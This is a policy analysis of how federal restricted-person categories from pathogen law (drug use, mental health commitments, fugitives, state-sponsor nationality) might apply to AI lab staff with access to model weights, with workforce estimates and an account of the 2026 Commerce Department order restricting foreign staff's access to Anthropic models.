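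In gun law, the phrase reached the Supreme Court in the case of Ali Hemani, a Texas man. During a search of his home, he handed over a gun and told officers he used marijuana about every other day. Prosecutors charged him under section 922(g)(3). They did not try to show that his drug use had ever made him dangerous, or that he had done anything with the gun except keep it at home. The government argued that the bar applied automatically to anyone who regularly used any amount of any controlled drug without a prescription.

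On 18 June 2026 all nine justices agreed that this prosecution violated the Second Amendment, the right to keep and bear arms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026). The government must show that a gun restriction resembles historical ones, and it had cited old laws against "habitual drunkards". Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, found the resemblance too weak. The old laws concerned people who could not manage their lives because of drinking, were aimed at vice and disorder more than at armed violence, and generally required some legal process before a person was restricted.

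Gorsuch described the ruling as narrow. The government may still be able to prosecute addicts for having guns, along with people who are intoxicated at the time and people whose drug use it can prove to be dangerous. The Court also left alone the gun bans for people with felony convictions or mental health commitments, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, noted.

The ruling does not affect the pathogen law, because nobody has a constitutional right to handle anthrax. The same would be true of a rule for model weights. Hemani also argued, in the *Brief for Respondent* (2026), that "unlawful user" is unconstitutionally vague, since courts have tried for years to define it without success. That objection could matter here because it applies to criminal laws on any subject, though the Court decided the case without relying on it. A rule for weights could avoid the problem by specifying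 which drugs count and over what period.

Marijuana would probably be the drug that mattered most at an AI company. Twenty-four states have lifted at least some of their criminal penalties for recreational use by adults, but federal law determines who is an unlawful user. On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department moved marijuana products approved by the Food and Drug Administration, and marijuana sold under a state medical licence, from Schedule I, the strictest of the five federal drug schedules, to Schedule III. The Congressional Research Service concluded in *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) that patients with a state medical certificate now appear to be allowed to possess the drug under federal law.

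Such a patient is arguably no longer an "unlawful user". But the FBI's 2012 definition depends on a physician's prescription, and state medical marijuana patients get a certificate instead. Unless the FBI has updated the definition, a scientist who follows her state's rules could still have trouble with the form.

The government has also proposed moving all marijuana to Schedule III. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) ended its hearing on the proposal on 15 July 2026 (Caceres and Steel, *Loper Bright Unlikely To Upend DEA Rescheduling Challenges*, 2026). In October the judge refused to reopen the hearing, according to NORML, which campaigns for legal marijuana (*Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026). By 6 November the parties had filed their final briefs and were waiting for the judge's recommendation (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents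 File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026). Opponents are also challenging the April order in the federal appeals court in Washington, where the proposed schedule runs to February 2027 (Legal 500, *The Week In Weed*, 2026).

Recreational marijuana users would stay in category (D) even if all marijuana moved to Schedule III because, according to the Congressional Research Service, recreational use would still be a federal crime. To take them out of the category, the government would have to remove marijuana from the schedules altogether, or Congress would have to change the category.

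About 17.7 million Americans use marijuana daily or nearly every day, according to *The Supreme Court has a marijuana problem*, a newspaper column by a law professor (Feldman, 2026). That is roughly 6 or 7 percent of adults. If AI staff used it at the same rate, a company that gave 1,000 people access to its weights would have 60 to 70 frequent users among them. Some would have a medical certificate, but the category also includes people who use the drug less often, so the total could well be higher. Engineers in California may use it more than the average American, and staff who grew up in countries with strict drug laws may use it less.

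The category includes more than marijuana users. In his opinion, Gorsuch mentioned a husband who regularly takes his wife's sleeping pills and a student who uses a friend's Adderall, a prescription stimulant, to study for exams. Both would be unlawful users under the government's reading and under the FBI's definition. Some software engineers probably also take other people's Adderall before a deadline.

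A company has some reason to care about drug use. A person who buys illegal drugs deals with criminals, may need money, and has something to hide. Someone who is often intoxicated may be careless with passwords. Unlike a conviction, drug use is something a person can stop. The government's lawyer, Sarah Harris, made a similar point in oral argument at the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Hemani*, defending the gun bar as temporary, lasting only while frequent use continues.

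Barring frequent marijuana users from access to model weights might do little to prevent theft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people across the industry have access and that ten of them would steal the weights if they could. Suppose also that 650 of the 10,000 are frequent marijuana users, and that these users are three times as likely as their colleagues to be thieves. Barring them all would then remove one or two of the ten thieves and almost 650 people who would never have stolen anything. Nobody has shown that marijuana users are more likely to steal at all.

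A mandatory bar could also make the blackmail problem worse. An engineer who would lose her access for a single "yes" on a federal form has a reason to lie, and anyone who knows the truth can threaten to report her. Non-citizens have even more reason to keep quiet, because admitting a drug offence to the government can endanger their immigration status. Some states, including California, also limit what employers may do about off-duty marijuana use. For people who handle model weights, the problems worth acting on are addiction, intoxication at work and buying from dealers who could pressure them. Managers and colleagues are more likely to notice these than a form is to reveal them.

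### Mental health rulings and commitments

Category (F) has two parts, and the FBI defines both by an official body's decision. A person has been "adjudicated as a mental defective" if a court, board or similar authority has found that, because of mental illness or very low intelligence, they are a danger to themselves or others or cannot manage their own affairs. This includes defendants whom a court finds insane and service members whom a military court finds unfit to stand trial.

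A person has been "committed to a mental institution" if a court, board, commission or other lawful authority formally ordered it, whether for mental illness or drug use. Voluntary admission and stays for observation don't count. Neither does ordinary treatment with a psychiatrist or therapist, which is why the category did not cover Bruce Ivins.

One reason to leave out voluntary treatment is that scientists might otherwise avoid getting help. Another is that a formal order leaves a record analysts can look for and usually gives the person a chance to contest it.

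The category has no time limit. The Supreme Court observed in a 1983 gun case that a person who "has been" committed stays barred even after being cured and released. So a woman committed by a court at 19 after a suicide attempt would still be a restricted person at 45, even if she had been well for 25 years. In principle, she could apply for relief under gun law, but the pathogen law gives her no way to show that she has recovered.

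There is little evidence on whether such a history predicts harm by insiders. Research on mental illness and harm to others has mostly studied violence, and tends to find that drug or alcohol abuse accounts for much of the added risk. Stealing a file takes access, a motive and some planning, so these findings may not apply to theft. The biosecurity board that opposed a national reliability programme in 2009 cited a similar lack of evidence. The pathogen programme's own numbers don't help either, because people restricted under category (F) don't get access, so nobody knows what they would have done with it.

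The case for applying this category to people who handle model weights is that it depends on an official finding. A company shouldn't let a man copy its most valuable file if a court found last year that he was dangerous or could not manage his own affairs. Such a finding is also a fairer reason to exclude someone than a manager's impression that a colleague seems unstable.

The lifelong bar treats a mental health finding from 20 years ago the same as one from last year, but the older finding is weak evidence about the person today. Another problem, for staff from abroad, is that some governments have used psychiatric hospitals to lock up their critics. The FBI's definition of a commitment is not limited to US authorities, although its databases would rarely contain foreign commitments. If a rule for model weights included mental health at all, it would be better to count only recent findings,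 let people show that they have recovered, and leave most cases to an assessment of present conduct, like the one laboratories make for staff who work with the most dangerous pathogens.

### Fugitives and dishonorable discharges

In the instructions for the FD-961, the FBI defines a fugitive as anyone with an active warrant, "regardless of reason". The warrant can be for a misdemeanor charge or for avoiding testimony in a criminal case.

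A person hiding from the police is easy to blackmail and may disappear at any time, so a company has good reason to withhold weight access until the matter is resolved. The fugitive category is also easy to apply and excludes hardly anyone, and a person can leave it by going to court. Because the workforce includes many foreign nationals, the rule needs to specify whose warrants count. Otherwise, a foreign government could issue a warrant for a critic who works as an engineer at an American company, and a mandatory bar would cut off that engineer's access.

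The discharge category covers only a dishonorable discharge, or the equivalent dismissal of an officer, imposed by a general court-martial. A bad-conduct discharge, which is less severe, does not count.

A general court-martial is a criminal trial, and the offences that lead to a dishonorable discharge are usually serious enough to put the person in category (B) as well. One argument for keeping the discharge category is that a service member who sold secrets or deserted has already broken a duty of trust similar to that of staff with weight access. But a company could act on the conviction itself, which is more informative than the type of discharge. The category also covers only discharges from the US armed forces, not those from other countries' militaries.

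## The state-sponsor bar applied to an AI lab's staff

The US now lists three countries as state sponsors of terrorism: Cuba, Iran and North Korea. Under category (G)(i) of the pathogen law, their nationals are restricted persons unless they are US citizens or have green cards. The list does not include China and Russia, the governments people most often worry will steal AI models. A company with a research staff of 1,000 that copied this category might have to keep about ten of them away from its weights. If it added China and Russia, the number could pass 200.

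### How the list has changed

| Country | Time on the list |
|---|---|
| Cuba | March 1982 to 2015; January 2021 to January 2025; again since 20 January 2025 |
| Iran | Since January 1984 |
| North Korea | 1988 to 2008; again since November 2017 |
| Syria | December 1979 to 24 August 2026 |
| Sudan | August 1993 to 2020 |
| Libya | 1979 to 2006 |
| Iraq | 1979 to 2004, with a gap |

All seven countries were on the list when Congress wrote the nationality bar in October 2001. The bar now covers three, although Congress has not changed its wording. KALW (2015), a San Francisco radio station, gives the original listing dates for Cuba, Iran, Syria and Sudan, and *State Sponsors of Terrorism* (Morton, 2017) gives most of the others.

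The list of state sponsors of terrorism changed three times in 2025 and 2026. The Biden administration removed Cuba in January 2025, and President Trump put it back a week later, according to The Week's *Why Cuba and 3 other countries are on the State Sponsors of Terrorism list*. Trump notified Congress of Syria's removal on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 24 August, when a 45-day review period ended without Congress blocking it, according to Anadolu Agency's *What Syria's removal from US terrorism list means*.

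These decisions immediately affect individual scientists. A Syrian microbiologist on a work visa was a restricted person on 23 August and eligible for approval the next day. A Cuban colleague would have been barred until 2015, eligible from then until 2021, and barred since, except for one week.

The stated reasons for relisting Cuba and removing Syria had nothing to do with the scientists. JURIST's *US State Department returns Cuba to list of state sponsors of terrorism* (2021) reported that the State Department accused the Cuban government of giving "safe harbor to terrorists" when it relisted the country in 2021. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Syria was removed in recognition of its new government's steps away from terrorism, and that the removal would open the country to private investment. Syria's government had called the listing the last major obstacle to investment, according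 to The Straits Times' *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor list, lifting major investment obstacle* (2026).

If a rule for model weights used the same list, an engineer could gain or lose access because of a negotiation over trade or fugitives. The company would have no say in the change and might get no warning of it.

### Why China is not on it

The legal test for listing a country is repeated support for international terrorism, and espionage does not count toward it. Congress created the list in 1979 to restrict trade and aid, then reused it in 2001 in a pathogen law aimed at terrorists.

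Even if the evidence met the legal test, the Secretary could not sensibly add China just to protect AI models, because listing a country has other consequences. The United States must oppose loans to it from the World Bank and similar lenders, ban nearly all arms sales to it, and require export licences for goods with military uses. The country also loses its immunity from certain lawsuits in US courts. To cover China, a rule for weights would therefore have to name it or use a different list, as some other US laws do.

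The bar has some relevance to AI companies, because two of the three listed countries steal technology. North Korea is the clearest case, since its workers have obtained remote jobs at American technology companies. But they used false or borrowed identities, so a rule barring North Korean nationals would not have stopped them unless employers had found out who the applicants really were.

### Where AI researchers come from

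The best figures come from samples of researchers who published at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, sampled them for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace extended the series to the 2025 conference in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026.

| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
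|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China, all authors | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| First degree from the US, all authors | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| First degree from China, authors working in the US | 27% | 38% | about 42% |
| First degree from the US, authors working in the US | 31% | 37% | – |

ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025) gives the 2022 figures for authors working in the US. Carnegie reports that the share with Chinese first degrees rose by four percentage points after 2022, which gives the 42 percent. That figure is approximate because Carnegie's 2022 figures differ slightly from MacroPolo's. *The Economist*'s separate analysis of 2025 authors put the share at about 35 percent, according to *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper VnEconomy.

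ITIF, a technology policy think tank, concluded from the 2022 numbers that the United States had come to rely more on researchers from China than on its own. A one-point gap is too small to support that conclusion. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a sample of 867 authors with a margin of error of seven points, and the margin is wider for subgroups such as authors working in the US. Carnegie's sample is larger, at more than 10,000 authors.

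None of these figures measures citizenship, which is a bigger problem for anyone writing an access rule. MacroPolo and Carnegie assign people to the country of their first degree. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) call this "a rough proxy" for origin. The AI scientist Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so by this method she is American in origin. The AI researcher Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua in Beijing, so he would count as Chinese in origin whatever his citizenship.

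The method also misses changes in status. MacroPolo (2020) described everyone working outside the country of their first degree as "immigrants or foreign nationals", and its 2022 edition shortened this to "foreign nationals". Many of them have probably become citizens of the country where they work. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who had been at US institutions in 2019, and found that 87 still were in 2025. In those six years, many of them could have obtained green cards, and those who already had one could have become citizens.

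Figures for individual companies are even looser, and they variously count people by origin, place of study and apparent ethnicity. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, according to a leaked list, and that 15 percent of the contributors to GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had at least one degree from a Chinese university. When OpenAI presented an image generator in April 2026, social media users estimated from appearance that at least half of the young Asian researchers around its chief executive were ethnically Chinese.

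Companies rarely publish their staff's citizenship. The US government publishes how many petitions each employer files for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, but not the nationalities of each company's staff. Those counts also omit green-card holders and staff on other visas. Across all industries, people born in India have received about seven in ten H-1B approvals in recent years, so an AI company's engineers may well include more Indian nationals than the conference data suggest.

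### A lab of 1,000 people

Suppose that an AI company in the United States has 1,000 research staff, who come from the following places:

- 370 from the United States;
- 380 from China;
- 20 from Cuba, Iran or North Korea, nearly all of them Iranian;
- 20 from Russia;
- 210 from elsewhere, such as India, Europe and Canada.

Suppose also that, of the 630 from abroad, 20 percent have become US citizens, 30 percent have green cards, and 50 percent are on visas, with the same split for every country. Nobody in the example is a refugee or has a second nationality. The American and Chinese shares are ITIF's figures for 2022. The other numbers are guesses, because nobody has published real ones.

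Four possible rules would then have these effects:

- **The pathogen rule as it stands** excludes nationals of the three listed countries who are on visas. That is half of 20, or 10 people.
- **The same rule with China and Russia added** excludes half of 420, or 210 people, of whom 190 are Chinese.
- **The five-country rule without the green-card exemption** excludes everyone from those countries who isn't a US citizen. That is 80 percent of 420, or 336 people.
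- **A rule against all foreign persons**, in the sense of the export rules, excludes everyone on a visa, or half of 630. That is 315 people.

The US government has already imposed a rule against all foreign persons. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to release two of its models to any "foreign person", wherever located, without a licence. Officials had earlier floated barring foreign staff at US labs from the most advanced models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

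The next table shows how the results change with the assumptions. In the rows with fewer or more staff from China, the number of staff from the United States changes to keep the total the same.

| Assumption | Pathogen rule | China and Russia added | Five countries, no green-card exemption | All foreign persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 210 | 336 | 315 |
| 150 staff from China | 10 | 95 | 152 | 200 |
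| 500 staff from China | 10 | 270 | 432 | 375 |
| Settled staff: 40% citizens, 40% green cards, 20% visas | 4 | 84 | 252 | 126 |
| Recent arrivals: 5% citizens, 15% green cards, 80% visas | 16 | 336 | 399 | 504 |

The pathogen rule never excludes more than 16 people in these cases. Doubling the number of Iranians would double its effect, but it would still exclude only a few percent of staff. The rule is severe for the people it excludes, but a company could manage without them.

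The other results depend heavily on the share of staff on visas, the number outsiders know least about. Let *n* be the number of staff from the barred countries and *f* the number from all foreign countries. Let *v* be the share of each group on visas and *g* the share with green cards. A rule that exempts green-card holders excludes *n* × *v* people. Without the exemption it excludes *n* × (*v* + *g*), and a rule against all foreign persons excludes *f* × *v*. The five-country rule without the exemption therefore excludes more people than the rule against all foreign persons whenever *n*/*f* is larger than *v*/(*v* + *g*). In the starting case the two ratios are 0.67 and 0.63, so a small change in staffing would reverse the order.

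The starting case probably undercounts the people excluded, for two reasons. First, the law caps the share of employment-based green cards that can go to people born in any one country, so applicants born in China and India wait longer than others. If 60 percent of the staff from China were on visas instead of 50, adding China and Russia would exclude 248 people instead of 210. Second, some staff with American first degrees are foreign nationals who came to the United States for college. If 40 of those 370 staff were Chinese nationals on visas, the bar would exclude another 40 people.

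The GPT-5 figure gives a lower estimate. If 15 percent of a lab's staff came from China, adding China and Russia to the bar would exclude 95 people, fewer than half as many as in the starting case. Contributors to a commercial model may differ considerably from authors at an academic conference, because they include many engineers and product staff who don't publish. But the figure counts people with Chinese degrees, so it omits Chinese nationals who studied only in the United States.

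A company doesn't need to give all 1,000 people access to the weights. If 100 jobs require it, the company can mostly fill them with people the rule permits, at least for routine work such as running storage systems. This is harder when the person who best understands a training problem is one of the 210 the rule bars. She might be able to work through a colleague or on a smaller model, but more slowly.

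### What adding China would gain and cost

The argument for adding China is that the pathogen rule omits the country people worry about most, whose government can also put pressure on researchers through family at home. Of the 100 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed, ten had left to work for Chinese companies or universities. If the example lab's 380 staff from China moved at the same rate, about 38 would leave for such jobs over six years. These are ordinary career moves, and a company can end someone's access when she gives notice, but a person planning to take a file could copy it before then.

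The family argument also applies to green-card holders and naturalized citizens, whose parents may still live in China. In the starting case, adding China and Russia with the green-card exemption leaves out 126 green-card holders and 84 naturalized citizens from the five countries, many of whom have relatives there. Removing the exemption would cover the green-card holders but not the naturalized citizens. Congress could defend the exemption by arguing that green-card holders have been through another government check and have more to lose by leaving. Those are reasons to treat them differently, but they concern commitment to the United States and don't address the concern about their relatives.

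The main drawback is the effect on recruitment. ITIF accepts that theft of American technology by some Chinese researchers is a legitimate concern, but argues for better security without alienating the rest. Carnegie found that in 2025 the United States gained 2,145 more researchers than it lost, while China lost a net 1,729. But the share of researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025, which Carnegie attributes to better jobs in China and tighter US visa restrictions. A bar on weight access would give Chinese researchers another reason to stay in China, though nobody has measured how strong that reason would be.

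Some evidence suggests that suspicion itself drives people away, but it comes from universities. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government, and note that many of the prominent prosecutions of Chinese researchers collapsed. Yet 87 of their 100 researchers stayed through those years, so the effect on people already in the country seems to have been modest.

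Someone who leaves can also take knowledge that no access rule protects. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models compete with American ones. He did not need to copy anyone's weights to do that. If a bar persuaded more researchers to follow him, Chinese companies would gain their skills even with the American company's weights secure.

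### Second passports

The example assumed that everyone has one nationality, but an engineer could be born in Tehran, move to Canada as a child, become a Canadian citizen, and later work in San Francisco on a work visa. The pathogen law bars someone who "is a national" of a listed country and doesn't address dual nationality. Iran generally continues to regard people like her as Iranian and makes it difficult to give up the nationality. If Iranian law determines whether she is an Iranian national, she is a restricted person, even if she travels only on her Canadian passport.

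The same reading would cover her cousin, born in Toronto to an Iranian father, even if he had never been to Iran or applied for an Iranian document, because Iranian nationality passes from father to child wherever the child is born. The FBI's databases probably wouldn't show his Iranian nationality, so the result could depend on whether he knew about the rule and thought to mention it. No court seems to have decided how far the phrase extends.

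US export rules differ from the state-sponsor bar here. Under those rules, a person's nationality for a deemed export depends on their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so both people would count as Canadian.

Adding China would produce another oddity, because Chinese nationals lose their nationality when they settle abroad and voluntarily become citizens of another country. The bar would not cover an engineer born in Shanghai who settled in Canada and became a citizen, but it would cover his colleague from Tehran. Both may have parents in the country where they were born, and so be open to the same pressure through family, yet the rule would treat them differently because Iran and China have different citizenship laws.

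A rule for weights could avoid this by considering only a person's most recent citizenship, as the export rules do. But someone could then escape the bar by acquiring a new citizenship, which some countries sell. A company could deal with the few suspicious cases individually.

### Lapsed visas and entry bans

A French researcher on an H-1B visa who loses her job when her employer closes her team usually has up to 60 days to find another employer, change her immigration status or leave the country. During that time she is not unlawfully in the United States, so category (E) does not cover her. Her old employer has also ended her access to its weights, so she has none to steal. If her new employer files its petition on day 70, she may already have become a restricted person. She could remain one until the immigration service excuses the delay or she leaves and returns.

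The gap shows that somebody missed a deadline, which is poor evidence that she would steal a model. Losing a job may give a person a grievance, but that is equally true of an American on the same team.

Strictly, a visa permits travel to the United States, while a separate record shows how long the person may stay, so a visa can expire while its holder is still there lawfully. Taken literally, the Federal Select Agent Program's requirement of a "valid visa" would exclude some of these people. A rule for model weights should refer to permission to stay instead.

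Even someone whose papers are in order would face a delay when changing jobs. The programme does not transfer an approval from one laboratory to another, so the new employer must nominate the person and wait for a full new check. AI researchers often move between companies, and under the same system each move could mean weeks without access, for citizens as well as foreigners. A central approval that stayed with the person, and that each employer could confirm, would avoid much of the wait.

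The entry bans of 2025 and 2026 cover a separate list of countries. In June 2025 President Trump suspended or limited entry for nationals of 19 countries, and from January 2026 he extended the restrictions to about twice as many. The countries included Iran and Cuba, but also Afghanistan, Haiti and, in the longer list, Nigeria. China and Russia were not included. An Afghan engineer already in the United States on a valid visa did not become unlawfully present because of the ban. Since Afghanistan is not a state sponsor of terrorism either, she could still work with anthrax if the FBI found no other reason to bar her.

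Her position would be fragile, however. If she went home for a funeral and her visa expired while she was away, she might be unable to return to the United States for the check. In December 2025 the immigration service also put applications from nationals of the 19 countries on hold, including those for green cards. An Iranian usually leaves category (G)(i) by getting a green card, so a hold on her application would keep her in it.

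### Staff in London and Zurich

Category (E) applies to people who are unlawfully "in the United States", so it cannot apply to an engineer in London, even one who is in Britain without permission. This gap hardly matters for pathogens, because the registered laboratories and the people who handle their samples are in the United States. An AI company, however, may keep its weights in a data centre in Iowa and let an employee in Zurich read them. Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London.

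Unlike category (E), the state-sponsor bar applies to people abroad, and it is harsher on them than on people in the United States. An Iranian in San Francisco leaves the category when she gets a green card, but an Iranian with the permanent right to live in Britain stays in it, because only permanent residence in the United States counts. She would still be a restricted person after 20 years in London, even if she had passed the British government's vetting. Even becoming a British citizen might not take her out of the category if Iran still considered her a national.

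A rule against all foreign persons would bar nearly everyone in an overseas office from the weights. If the example lab had another 100 staff in London, five of them US citizens and none with a green card, the rule would exclude the other 95, including almost every British employee.

The checks would also be hard to carry out. The pathogen programme checks only people who are in the United States, so the London staff would have to fly over and wait, perhaps for weeks. The FBI's databases are mostly American and would hold little about them. The British authorities have better records, but would need a legal basis to search them for an American company's access rule.

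For overseas staff, a rule would need to replace "unlawfully in the United States" with "unlawfully in the country where the person works", and treat permanent residents of chosen allied countries like green-card holders. Those countries would also have to agree to run the checks. Until they did, a company could require people outside the United States to work with the model through a system that does not let them copy it.

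## The 2026 federal actions over Anthropic's foreign staff

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department required one AI company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own employees, could have access to either of its two newest models. Three months earlier, a Pentagon official had told a federal court that Anthropic's Chinese employees were a security risk. The government did not publicly accuse any employee of stealing anything in either case.

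### From the order to its withdrawal

The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are versions of one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop it from doing some kinds of cybersecurity work. It offered Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, only to selected organizations.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence for any export or transfer of the models to any country, or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement applied to a foreign engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90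 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Anthropic turned both models off for all its customers that evening because it could not quickly work out which customers were foreign persons. It was better placed to identify foreign persons among its own staff, because US employers must check every new hire's right to work, and a company that files for an H-1B visa must certify whether it needs an export licence for the technology the worker will use. According to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the law and national security website Just Security, Anthropic cut off its foreign employees' access too.

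Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not give the facts behind this claim. Anthropic believed that the government was reacting to a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company described the technique as narrow and said it had found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, backed its position in an open letter two days later.

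Officials and Anthropic's engineers then negotiated. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter letting "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, citing safeguards and progress in the talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown analysed both letters in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The second letter exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

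| Who needed a licence | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | After 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's foreign staff, for Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trusted partners and their foreign staff, for Mythos 5 | Yes | No | No |
| All other foreign persons, for either model | Yes | Yes | No |

On paper, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could therefore use the less restricted version during the last four days of the episode, but not the version built for the public. Officials were probably dealing with the most urgent customers first and may not have considered such engineers.

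### Who counted as foreign

Anthropic said publicly that the order covered "any foreign national", and NDTV Profit (2026) described the affected staff as employees who are not US citizens. Lutnick's letter used a narrower term, "foreign person", which under the export rules excludes permanent residents. He was writing under those rules and put the term in quotation marks, as lawyers do with defined terms. Unless he gave it a different meaning elsewhere in the letter, Anthropic's green-card holders needed no licence.

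In the example lab of 1,000 staff, 504 are not US citizens, but only 315 are foreign persons as export rules define the term. Anthropic has not published how many people it cut off, or whether they included green-card holders. A company given 90 minutes to act and threatened with prosecution had strong reason to shut out anyone whose status was doubtful and correct mistakes later. A rule for weight access should therefore use a defined term and give companies time to check people against it.

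### The legal basis and the objections

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exports of civilian technology with military uses. It allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817). The second comes from section 744.22 of the export regulations, which allows the department to tell a particular company that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk of its product reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. This notice, known as an "is informed" letter, binds the company as soon as it arrives, and the department does not have to publish a rule first.

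Mayer Brown accepted that the government had some factual basis for concern, given the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws, but questioned how far the powers extended. Section 744.22 concerns a specified group of countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for foreign persons of every nationality. A British engineer at Anthropic therefore needed a licence because of a risk involving Chinese and Russian spies. Lutnick could have written a narrower order under the same section.

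A more basic objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but the model stays in the data centre. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department's export bureau advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Members of Congress had also proposed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access. This suggests its sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power, although legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt.

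It is also unclear what kind of controlled item an AI model is. The Act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had controlled model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. According to Mayer Brown, treating the model itself as the controlled item would be a first.

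Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. Their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), focuses on procedure. They asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice steps in section 4817, what evidence it had of a military intelligence risk, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. An emergency may justify skipping public comment, but the last two of these questions have nothing to do with speed, and a company can't meet a standard without knowing what it is.

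The order was also in tension with the administration's own policy. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that explicitly ruled out mandatory government licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Critics said the Anthropic controls amounted to a licensing system.

No court has settled these objections. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's powers. Lutnick's withdrawal of the order makes a ruling on the main question unlikely. A future challenge would also be harder than most suits against federal agencies because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to argue that an agency acted unreasonably. A challenger would have to show that the department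 exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

### Using a model and holding its weights

Lutnick's order applied to the "export, re-export, or transfer" of the models and did not distinguish between prompting a model and holding a copy of it, so it barred foreign staff from both. Prompting a model and holding a copy raise different risks, and the legal basis for restricting each is different.

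The jailbreak raised the risk of people misusing the model. If a jailbreak can get Fable 5 to write an attack on a bank's network, an American criminal can use it as easily as a foreign one, from anywhere. Anthropic's staff had little need of a jailbreak, since some of them worked on the version without the safeguards. The danger from staff with weight access is that one of them will copy the weights.

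The remote-access objection mostly doesn't apply to downloading weights. An engineer in Zurich who downloads them has received the item itself, much as if she had been sent a blueprint. The department would still have to establish that weights are a controlled item, as the AI Diffusion Rule tried to do. But a rule that restricted only copying would require a far narrower use of export law than Lutnick's, and foreign staff could still do any work that needs only prompts and answers.

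Prompting a model also carries risks. Just Security points out that the model's answers can be controlled technology. An employee who tests an unreleased model on questions about chemical weapons might receive information that the company would need a licence to give her. Someone who uses a model heavily can also train a smaller imitation on its answers. But a company can record prompts and answers and act on what it finds, while it can't recall a copy of the weights. This is a reason to put the strictest rules on access to the weights and to manage use of a running model mainly through monitoring.

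The same distinction affects companies that buy AI services. A hospital in Ohio might employ an Indian programmer who is on a visa and whose coding software sends requests to Fable 5 in the background. Another law firm's note on Mondaq (2026) warned customers that such indirect use could count as a deemed export. The problem rarely arises with weights, because customers of a company like Anthropic normally don't receive them.

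### The industry-wide bar that officials dropped

The Information, a technology news site, reported that before the Anthropic letter, administration officials had floated a broader measure that would bar foreign employees at US AI companies from access to frontier (the most advanced) models. According to Just Security, which relays the report, industry opposition kept the idea out of the June executive order.

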